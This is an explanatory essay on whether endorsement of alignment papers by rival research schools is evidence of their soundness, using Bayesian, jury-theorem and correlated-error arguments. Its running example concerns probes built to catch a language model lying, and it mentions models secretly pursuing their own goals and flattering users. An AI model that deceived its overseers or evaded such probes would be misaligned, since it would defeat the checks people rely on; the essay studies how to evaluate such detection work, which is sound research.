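# Is agreement between rival schools of AI alignment research evidence that the research is correct?

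## Who would be agreeing, and about what?

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. The field is young and divided into schools, whose members share methods, assumptions and a view of what makes the problem hard. Researchers in one school often doubt that another school's work matters. When people from several schools nevertheless endorse the same paper, it is natural to take it more seriously, especially since the field has few other ways to check its results. Whether this is reasonable depends first on who these people are and what exactly they endorsed.

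### Why much alignment research has no direct check

A team that wants a language model to do better arithmetic can count the right answers. The equivalent test for alignment would be to give a powerful system real responsibilities and see whether it abuses them, but nobody can run that test safely. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) conclude that research must instead target proxies for alignment, such as honesty tests, tools that read a model's internal states, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how strongly a good score on a proxy supports the conclusion that a system is aligned.

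That last step is what they call a fuzzy task. They take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People recognise a photograph of a bus, for example, even though they struggle to specify what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could recover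 from the mistake because they could go on testing, but in alignment, a mistaken verdict that a system is safe may lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Researchers dispute how much of the field is in this position. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Some resembles normal science, with experiments, rival interpretations and further predictions to test. The rest is conceptual, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, with no answer to look up afterwards. Carlsmith puts a large part of alignment research in the second group and expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. The AI Security Institute's researchers are more pessimistic, because even after a clean experiment on a proxy, someone must still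 make the fuzzy inference from the proxy to alignment. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Carlsmith accepts that any argument for a system's safety is at least partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

For conceptual questions, most of the available evidence is expert judgement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define these as questions that have no accessible true answer or accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. They left the big questions open and had experts rate individual arguments.

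### The schools

Any map of the field is contestable, and the one below is coarse.

Some researchers seek a mathematical theory of agents, work often called "agent foundations". They think the hard part is conceptual. In their view, nobody can say precisely what it means for a system to have a goal, or to reason about a world that contains the system itself, and without such an account engineers do not know what they are trying to build. The *Research Agendas* list on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work appears, includes two examples from 2018: Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks theorems about agents that learn, and *Embedded Agents*, on agents that are part of the world they act in.

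A much larger group does empirical work on current models. Its members train a model, measure how it misbehaves, change the training and measure again. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* uses the common name "prosaic alignment" for the idea behind this work, that people will train future superintelligent systems much as they train today's, by reinforcing good behaviour and discouraging bad. On this view, the hard part is the practical work of finding failures and fixing them in ways that last as models grow. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do work of this kind, mostly at AI companies. The review also lists the approach's assumptions, including that progress is fairly smooth and that a model is unlikely to deceive well at its first attempt.

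Interpretability researchers think good behaviour is not enough reason to trust a model. A model may behave well in every test for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, so they think the hard part is finding out what the model computes. They try to reverse-engineer this from the model's internal numbers, hoping to predict its behaviour in new situations. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering alone. Its headcount estimates are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

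Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. This is a problem because today's training depends on people who can tell good output from bad. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another is to break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

Finally, some people think current approaches cannot succeed. A well-known statement of this view is Nate Soares's 2022 essay "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge". *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* likewise says that most technical safety work makes no progress on the hard part. It calls this sentiment common, but says there is less agreement about what the hard part is. These pessimists agree more on their conclusion than on their method, and two of them may reject the same paper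 for unrelated reasons.

The schools' memberships overlap a good deal. Arb Research lists Leo Gao of OpenAI under both reverse engineering and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Geoffrey Irving helped propose debate in 2018 and co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, which argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, cannot yet combine correlated pieces of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist, makes an exception for interpretability. Carlsmith quotes him as holding that people can see and verify its results. So when a pessimist and an interpretability researcher endorse the same work, their views may already have been closer than the labels suggest.

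### Four things a rater may endorse

"I think this is good work" can mean at least four things. The rater may believe that the reported result is true, so anyone who repeated the experiment would see the same numbers, or that the method is sound, meaning the experiment supports the paper's conclusion. The rater may instead believe that the research direction is worth funding, or that an AI system to which the findings apply is safe.

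Suppose a team trains a language model to lie on command about whether it has finished a task. The team builds a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal states to predict whether it is lying. On tasks not used to build the probe, it catches 95% of the lies. The team concludes that probes like this one can catch deception by models in ordinary use. An empirical researcher and a theorist of agents both review the paper.

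| What the rater is judging | Empirical researcher | Theorist of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The result is true | Yes | Yes |
| The method is sound | Yes: the probe worked on tasks it was not built on | No: lying on command may look different inside a model from lying in pursuit of a goal |
| The direction is worth funding | Yes: better probes would help to audit every new model | No: a far more capable system could have internal states that no such probe can read |
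| A system that passes the probe is safe | Safe enough to release, alongside other checks | No |

Both reviewers could truthfully say that the paper "holds up", but a summary that recorded two endorsements would leave out almost everything they disagree about. Whether the paper is sound also depends on how much its authors claim. If they had concluded only that the probe works on this model and these tasks, the theorist could have called the paper sound and still opposed any further spending on probes.

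Real ratings of correctness and overall quality can differ in the same way. Cooper and colleagues had raters score critiques of arguments separately on several qualities, including correctness, centrality (whether the critique attacks something the argument depends on) and overall quality. One critique disputes the claim that voters have no need to vote strategically under approval voting, which lets them back as many candidates as they like. Four raters scored its correctness between 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1, but its overall quality between 0.27 and 0.35. They agreed that the critique was right but not worth very much, so either set of scores alone would give a misleading picture of their views.

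The largest step is from sound papers to a safe system, and endorsing each paper does not amount to endorsing the system. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not secretly working towards goals of its own. Every paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how such systems work, and that theory is wrong, they fail together, and a reader who counted them as ten separate reasons for confidence would be far too confident.

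The main question is whether agreement between schools is evidence that a paper is sound, meaning that its conclusions are correct, or follow from its evidence to the extent its authors claim. Other researchers can often settle whether a result is true by repeating the work. Funding decisions depend on priorities as well as facts, and judgements about safety depend on a whole body of research. Readers can be right or wrong about whether a single paper is sound, but in alignment they often have no way to look up the answer. Unless otherwise stated, "endorsement" below means a judgement that a piece of research is sound.

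### Why the question has become practical

For a long time, whether agreement between rival schools was evidence of correctness affected little beyond reputations and grants. It began to matter more as AI systems started doing alignment research themselves. In 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* already combined training on human feedback with the aim of building AI systems that would advance alignment research. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence.

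By 2026, AI agents were producing results in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on a scalable oversight problem, how to get the best out of a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known faults of language models, such as flattery and deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers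 had proposed methods for seven of these faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs.

Both teams deliberately chose crisp tasks, where a score can determine who is right. Anthropic notes that most alignment problems are less clear-cut, and that the field's bottleneck could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. These problems have no score to train on, and expert ratings are one possible substitute. The usual technique is to collect ratings from people, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, then train the research model to produce work that the reward model scores highly.

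In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried a version of this on alignment research. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan the best first experiment for a given research proposal, using about 300 real proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert and wrote a report and a score for each plan. Training directly on those scores worked, but took up to about 100,000 of them. With a reward model that learned from the expert's full written reports, the same improvement needed a tenth as many, which is still roughly ten thousand. Cooper and colleagues report that their raters needed five to fifteen minutes for even a short argument and critique. At that pace, ten thousand ratings would take a human expert about 800 to 2,500 hours, and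 a panel drawn from several schools would need that much time from each school.

Human ratings seem to carry information that models lack. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a forum post, describes a model trained on expert ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments. Before this training, the model gave near-perfect scores to 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts considered almost worthless. Afterward, it gave such scores to none of them.

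It is hard to decide whose ratings to use. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so a goal such as "research at the level of the top human experts" raises the question of who chooses the experts. In practice the pool of raters can be very small. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, and the other five raters together supplied about a third of all ratings. A reward model also picks up the preferences of the people or models whose ratings it is trained on. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students and three language models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas from many fields, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The reward model trained on the second student's ratings put pairs of ideas in that student's order 80% of the time. The one trained on the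 first student's ratings matched the second student's order 75% of the time, and the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched it 46% of the time.

A further problem is that a model could do well on these ratings and still write unsound papers. The students in Gu and colleagues' study marked how much they liked or disliked each idea. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) replaces individual experts with the research community's feedback, measured by citations, and trains a model to propose ideas with high potential impact. Both measures indicate which directions look promising, the third of the four judgements above, not whether the finished papers are sound.

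One way to avoid choosing which experts should judge the work is to reward only work that raters from rival schools all endorse. The idea is that work accepted by such different readers is unlikely to flatter the prejudices of any one of them. Training on their endorsement may change how reliable it is, but the proposal first assumes that agreement between rivals is evidence of soundness even before any training.

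## Why would agreement between rivals count as evidence at all?

A reader who cannot check an alignment paper has to decide how much weight to give other people's approval of it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed the general problem in the 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, in which a novice hears experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger group. Goldman argues that the group's size alone is not a reason to do so. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are.

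A second opinion can fail to add evidence even when it isn't an exact copy of the first. Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim, and a second expert, Y, then agrees. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y was more likely to agree with X on a true claim than on a false one. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees only 40% of the time, although such frequent disagreement may look like independent thinking. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in either case a "non-discriminating reflector".

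Y can do better in two ways. Y may reach the view independently of X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. Reviewers of a published paper mostly do the second, since they all read the same pages but can raise different objections.

### From agreement to probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, expresses Goldman's test numerically. The new odds on a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

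Suppose that 300 of 1,000 alignment papers are sound, and that each school endorses 70% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones. These figures are hypothetical, but it is plausible that a school would usually be right and still often be wrong. The first school endorses 210 of the 300 sound papers and 210 of the 700 unsound ones, so its endorsement raises the probability that a paper is sound from 30% to 50%.

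A second school now reads the 420 papers that the first one endorsed. Assume that the two schools' verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already know whether a paper is sound, learning one school's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. The second school then endorses 147 of the sound papers and 63 of the unsound ones, so 70% of the 210 papers that both schools endorse are sound. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so the odds that a paper is sound rise from 3:7 to even after the first endorsement and to 7:3 after the second.

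If the second school were one of Goldman's reflectors and endorsed 80% of what the first had endorsed, it would pass 168 sound papers and 168 unsound ones, and the probability that a paper endorsed by both schools is sound would stay at 50%. If it instead copied the first school's verdict half the time and judged for itself the other half, the probability would rise to about 57%. Goldman accordingly requires only partial conditional independence for a second opinion to count as evidence, though how much it counts depends on how close it comes to full independence.

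Agreement between two schools can be evidence even if neither school is confident. A reader who knew only one school's verdict, whichever school it was, would put the probability that the paper is correct at 50%. Averaging the two figures would give 50% again, ignoring the fact that two separate readings both favoured the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes methods of pooling opinions under which people who are each 70% confident can form a group that is 90% confident. Some philosophers defend this result by arguing that other people's confidence is itself evidence.

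David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. When followers have a choice of gurus and some skill in choosing, the size of a guru's following is weak evidence that the guru is reliable. This matters little for a single paper, because a reader who already knows the leading figure's reliability learns nothing more from the number of followers.

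The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who has no evidence of a connection between two experts may treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share an influence. On that view, a reader needs a positive reason to expect independence, and fifty endorsements from one large school may be worth little more than the first few. A long-standing disagreement between schools is such a reason, though its strength depends on how separate the schools really are.

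### Why a rival's approval is worth more than an ally's

Schools also want certain results to be true. In the earlier example of the lie-detecting probe, the empirical researcher hopes such probes will work, while the theorist of agents expects them to fail when they are most needed, so the same paper is welcome to one school and awkward for the other.

Suppose a school approves 90% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones when they favour its view. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that a paper is sound from 30% to only 39%. When papers go against its view, it approves 50% of sound ones and 10% of unsound ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability from 30% to 68%, almost as high as two endorsements did in the running example.

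People look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike. If a paper is unsound, there is a real flaw to find, but the flaws they see in a sound paper are only apparent, and a fair critic will eventually withdraw many of those objections. The extra scrutiny therefore tends to filter out a larger share of unsound papers than of sound ones, even if the school is no better at reading its opponents' work.

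Goldman treats interests and biases as a separate source of evidence about experts, and cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader learns little from a company's favourable report, since nearly all of the companies' reports are favourable. An unfavourable one deserves more attention because it runs against the sponsor's interest.

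The same arithmetic applies to two schools, assuming conditional independence. If both like a paper's conclusion and both endorse it, the probability that the paper is sound reaches 49%. If one likes the conclusion and the other dislikes it, joint endorsement brings the probability to 76%. Endorsement by the school that dislikes it would alone have given 68%. So when opposed schools are reported to agree about a paper, it matters whether either of them disliked its conclusion. Schools that are opposed in general may have no objection to a particular paper's conclusion, and their agreement is then closer to agreement between allies.

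Criticism, unlike agreement, is stronger evidence when it comes from a school whose view the paper supports. With these figures, a rejection by such a school cuts the probability that the paper is sound from 30% to about 10%. A rejection by a hostile school cuts it only to 19%, because hostile schools reject half of the sound papers too.

Reluctant approval from a rival is evidence only if the rival could have found a flaw in the work. A school that passed 10% of its opponents' sound papers and 10% of their unsound ones would be very hard to please, but its approval would not be evidence that a paper was sound. Something like this could happen when a rival lacks the skills to evaluate the work. For example, a theorist who cannot tell whether a probe's training data leaked into its test data may pass or fail the paper for reasons unrelated to whether it is sound.

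### Juries and crowds

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting several judges over one is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two conditions. The voters must be competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being correct and that this probability exceeds one half. Whether one voter is correct must also be independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

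If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. Competence matters as much as independence. If each of three judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so consulting more people makes the verdict less reliable. Adding less competent judges can also reduce accuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because that panel is right only 79% of the time. A reader who knows how each judge voted can avoid this loss by giving the better judge's verdict more weight.

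The proposal to trust work that all the rival schools endorse is stricter than requiring a majority. If a third school with the same 70% and 30% rates joins the running example, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule for accepting a paper | Sound papers accepted, of 300 | Unsound papers accepted, of 700 | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school endorses it | 210 | 210 | 50% |
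| Two of three schools endorse it | 235 | 151 | 61% |
| Both of two schools endorse it | 147 | 63 | 70% |
| All three schools endorse it | 103 | 19 | 84% |

Selecting only papers with unanimous support gives the highest proportion of sound papers, but it discards about two-thirds of all the sound ones. Someone who needs only a few results to build a safety case on may accept that loss. A lack of unanimous support is only weak evidence that a paper is wrong, because most sound papers lack it too.

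Condorcet's independence condition is very hard to meet, because voters who never speak to each other may still share evidence, concepts and methods that make them right or wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more defensible premises, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

A result about averages complicates the case for agreement. Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Let θ be the true value of some quantity, let each person i give an estimate sᵢ, and let c be the average of the estimates. Then:

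(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Page applies this to guesses at the weight of a steer, a case the statistician Francis Galton made famous. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the average guess was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, but the average guess was off by less than a pound.

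The theorem implies that if two pairs of reviewers have the same average individual error, the pair that disagrees more will have the more accurate average estimate. Suppose the lie-detecting probe would catch 60% of lies in ordinary use. If two reviewers both estimate 50%, each is wrong by 10 points, and so is their average. If two reviewers estimate 50% and 70%, each is also wrong by 10 points, but their average is exactly right. Most readers would still find the two who agree more convincing.

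But more disagreement is not always better. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a 2023 critique by Álvaro Romaniega, warns that greater diversity does not by itself guarantee a smaller error. If the reviewer who said 50% now says 30%, the variance of the two estimates rises from 100 to 400, but the average squared error of the individuals rises by more, and the pair's average goes from exactly right to 10 points too low. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no greater than the average squared error of its members. It does not guarantee that the crowd beats most of them.

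The theorem is compatible with the likelihood-ratio account because it only compares crowds with the same average error. A reader deciding whether to believe a paper does not know how large the reviewers' errors are, and agreement can be a sign that they are small. In the professional forecasts that *Wisdom of crowds* examined, a wider spread of estimates was associated with a larger crowd error, perhaps because the quantities that divide forecasters are also hard to predict. The theorem does give a reason not to manufacture agreement. If an organiser persuades the reviewer who said 70% to say 50%, the two reviewers now agree, but neither is closer to the truth than before and their average is further from it.

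*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses a 1994 version of the same identity, by Krogh and Vedelsby, to explain why a team of AI forecasters can beat its average member. A group's accuracy also depends on how its members come to differ. In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) simulated forecasters who could each attend to only some of the factors behind an outcome. In some runs they worked alone, and in others they could copy more successful peers. Some earned a fixed reward for a correct prediction, while others shared a pot with everyone who was right, so they earned most when few others were right. Working alone for a share of the pot produced the most accurate majorities but the least accurate individuals. A panel of raters may therefore be accurate as a group even if its members are not very accurate individually.

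Page is better known for the stronger claim that diversity can beat ability. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page modelled people who take turns improving a solution, each continuing where the last got stuck. Randomly chosen teams beat teams of the best individual performers, because the best performers tended to use similar methods and got stuck in the same places.

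Critics object that the theorem's result comes mostly from its assumptions. Romaniega lists ten, including that no solver makes a solution worse and that someone in the group can always improve on an answer that isn't the best. Together they imply that the random group always reaches the right answer unanimously, which real groups do not. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The most damaging assumption for cross-school agreement is that all solvers agree on how good each possible solution is. The schools of alignment research disagree about this, so the theorem gives little support to the idea of polling them.

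### The case against convergence

The philosopher Robert Hudson (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, an article in the journal *Principia*. He argues that reaching the same result by several different procedures has no special advantage.

Hudson first objects to arguments like the one above, which rely on conditional independence. Hudson imagines repeating a mediocre experiment, one that is right slightly more often than chance, with some trivial change. Given whether the hypothesis is true, Hudson reasons, the first result doesn't affect the probability of the second, so the two runs are conditionally independent. Anyone could then raise a hypothesis towards its maximum probability by repeating the same weak experiment, but scientists plainly don't get strong support so easily. And if trivial variation is enough, the diversity of the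 methods adds nothing to the support.

The weak step is the claim that the runs are conditionally independent. If the probe was tested only on lies that a model told on command, a second run on similar lies will repeat any error that choice caused. Even if the conclusion about ordinary deception is false, a misleading success on the first run makes another on the second very likely, so the second success has a likelihood ratio near 1. The same applies when a school rereads a paper a week later and endorses it again. Hudson recognises that matching results may come from elements the two procedures share, and that using very different procedures would help to rule this out. This is a reason to want diverse judges, since diversity makes conditional independence plausible.

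Hudson replies that any argument from agreement has to assume that the procedures are right more often than chance, and that once this is granted, one could simply use the same procedure repeatedly. But if a school judges 70% of papers correctly and gives the same verdict every time it reads a paper, it will still be right on 70% of them after ten readings, so the repetition adds no evidence.

A second kind of argument comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who compared models that shared one biological assumption but made different simplifying assumptions. If all the models gave similar results, Levins inferred that the results did not depend on the simplifications, and he described the truth as "the intersection of independent lies". In reply, Hudson imagines three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another has read Copernicus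 and found the arguments weak, and the third has read Ptolemy and found them strong. All three reach the same false conclusion by different routes.

The example does show that convergence doesn't guarantee correctness, but this is consistent with the likelihood-ratio account. In the running example, 63 of the 210 papers that both schools endorse are unsound. The three people's agreement is evidence for their belief only if they were likelier to hold it if it was true than if it was false. To the naked eye, the sky looks much the same either way, and the Church's teaching and Ptolemy's book would have been available in both cases. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hudson suggests that deferring to the experts of the day, or studying a respected book, is generally a reliable way to form beliefs, but what matters is its reliability on this question, and before the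 telescope it was not very reliable.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that when several witnesses to a crime agree on details such as the number of a taxi, their agreement is strong evidence even if none of them is very reliable. If the number has six random letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so two people who are guessing will almost never give the same one. But Hudson imagines a driver with a trick plate that displays a false number, so that all the witnesses see the plate clearly and agree on the wrong number.

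The witnesses' agreement still rules out guessing and makes independent slips of memory very unlikely, but it cannot rule out an error that would have fooled them all in the same way. How much it supports the number therefore depends on how common trick plates are, which only other evidence can show.

Two schools in the running example give the same verdict on 58% of papers, including many on which both are wrong, because there are only two verdicts to choose from. Agreement on something specific is much less likely to happen by accident. If a theorist and an empirical researcher, writing separately, both conclude that the probe's result holds for lies told on command but not for lies told in pursuit of a goal, their agreement is better evidence than if both had simply approved the paper.

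Hudson recommends looking for coherence instead of convergence. Investigators should use different procedures to establish different facts about an object, then ask whether the facts fit together. Galileo used the telescope to discover the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which geocentrism struggled to accommodate, rather than to find another route to the old conclusion about the sun and earth. Diversity is valuable on this view because some people can see properties that others miss.

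This advice suits alignment papers well, but it weakens cross-school agreement as evidence less than Hudson supposes. A paper is sound only if it is right in several respects, and reviewers from different schools are good at checking different ones. Suppose half of the 700 unsound papers have faulty statistics and the other half draw a faulty inference from the experiment to the behaviour of real systems. Empirical reviewers catch every statistical fault and miss every faulty inference, theorists do the reverse, and both pass all the sound papers. An empirical reviewer's approval then raises the probability that a paper is sound from 30% to 46%. If a second empirical reviewer also approves, the probability stays at 46%, but if a theorist also approves, it rises to 100%.

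In this extreme case, agreement between rivals is even stronger evidence than agreement between independent judges, because each rival catches exactly what the other misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems describes such negative correlation between judges as a rare but interesting possibility. This advantage depends on at least one school looking where the flaws are, and both schools would miss a flaw in an assumption they share.

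## How much of the evidence survives if the schools make the same mistakes?

Suppose all the schools assumed that a model's internal states are much the same in a test as in ordinary use. If they were wrong, a paper on lie-detecting probes could depend on the same mistake, and every school could read it carefully and still endorse it.

### A flaw that every school misses

In the running example, each school endorses 70% of the 300 sound papers and 30% of the 700 unsound ones. Let b be the share of unsound papers whose flaw every school misses, and suppose that every school endorses all of these papers. The schools judge the other unsound papers independently and endorse 30% of them, as before. The probability that all n schools endorse an unsound paper is then:

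b + (1 − b) × 0.3ⁿ

The probability that they all endorse a sound paper is still 0.7ⁿ. Dividing this by the expression above gives the likelihood ratio of unanimous endorsement.

This version of the model assumes that every school endorses any paper with a hidden flaw, which is plausible for some flaws. For example, if a probe's training data leak into its test data, the probe will score better than it should, and reviewers who miss the leak will be unusually impressed. Other hidden flaws make a paper look no better than a sound one. If the flaws were of this kind, each school would endorse 70% of the affected papers, and the first term of the formula would be b × 0.7ⁿ instead of b.

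The table gives the likelihood ratio of unanimous endorsement when b is 0.1, so 70 of the 700 unsound papers have a hidden flaw. The figure in brackets is the probability that a unanimously endorsed paper is sound.

| Number of schools | Independent errors | Papers with hidden flaws always pass | Papers with hidden flaws look sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 (50%) | 1.9 (45%) | 2.1 (47%) |
| 2 | 5.4 (70%) | 2.7 (54%) | 3.8 (62%) |
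| 3 | 12.7 (84%) | 2.8 (54%) | 5.9 (71%) |
| 4 | 29.6 (93%) | 2.2 (49%) | 7.7 (77%) |

If papers with hidden flaws always pass, a third school's endorsement adds almost no evidence, and a fourth's counts against a paper. Two schools jointly endorse 147 sound papers and about 127 unsound ones. The third school passes 70% of those sound papers and 69% of the unsound ones. That leaves 87 unsound papers, 70 of which have the hidden flaw. The fourth school again passes 70% of the sound papers but 86% of the unsound ones, so a paper it endorses is less likely to be sound than before. The fourth school is as good a judge as the others, but few of the papers that reach it have flaws it can catch, and it still rejects sound papers at the usual rate.

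The hidden flaws also raise each school's overall rate of endorsing unsound papers from 30% to 37%, so even a single endorsement is weaker evidence than before. The reversal would still occur if the schools caught enough of the ordinary flaws to keep the overall rate at 30%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.3 for one school, 3.4 for two, 3.1 for three and 2.3 for four.

If papers with hidden flaws look just as good as sound papers, each extra school that agrees strengthens the evidence, but the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/b, where b is the share of unsound papers with a flaw that every school misses. If b is 0.1, the limit is 10, and the probability that a paper is sound cannot exceed 81%. Unanimity could make a reader 99% confident only if no more than three of the 700 unsound papers had such a flaw. It is hard to know whether b is that small, because these flaws do not appear in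 anyone's reviews.

### What a correlated panel is worth

Blind spots are often partial, with some schools missing a flaw that others catch. Statisticians summarise this kind of overlap as a correlation, r, between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. If n judges are equally reliable and each pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one judge's error. For independent judges it would be 1/n times. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

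n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent judges. As the panel grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand judges would provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, developed this idea for people who consult experts before a decision. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how much uncertainty remains after someone consults a group of equally correlated experts, and how many independent experts would leave the same amount. They found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low". But the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated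 Votes* (1992) that a majority can still be more reliable than a single voter if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

The formula can overstate the strength of unanimous verdicts, because it describes the average error of a panel, not the chance that all its members are wrong together. In the version of the model where papers with hidden flaws always pass, the correlation between two schools' errors across all 1,000 papers is only about 0.14. Under the formula, four schools then count as 2.8 independent judges, yet unanimous endorsement by four schools is weaker evidence than unanimous endorsement by two.

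### Why separate judges fail together

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, trace shared errors to shared causes, using the example of jurors who judge a defendant more kindly when the sun is out. Suppose the defendant is innocent. One juror's vote to acquit is still evidence that the day was sunny, which makes it more likely that another juror also voted to acquit. The votes are correlated even given the defendant's innocence, because the weather influences both. Reviewers share a more important cause, the paper itself. If it omits a failed experiment, adding more reviewers does not make the omission easier to notice.

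Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest restoring independence by holding fixed every cause that the opinions share, including the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judges who are usually right may still be usually wrong when the evidence misleads them, and in those cases a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. A shared blind spot is an extreme example, since every school is wrong about all 70 papers with a hidden flaw.

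A software experiment shows that errors can be far from independent even when people work separately. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by commissioning several versions of a program from separate teams and using the majority output. In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

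Some inputs were harder to handle correctly than others, so good programmers tended to make mistakes on the same ones, even though they had not copied each other. The same could happen with papers. If some flaws are much harder to see than others, a flaw that one school misses is probably one of the hard ones, so another school is more likely than usual to miss it too.

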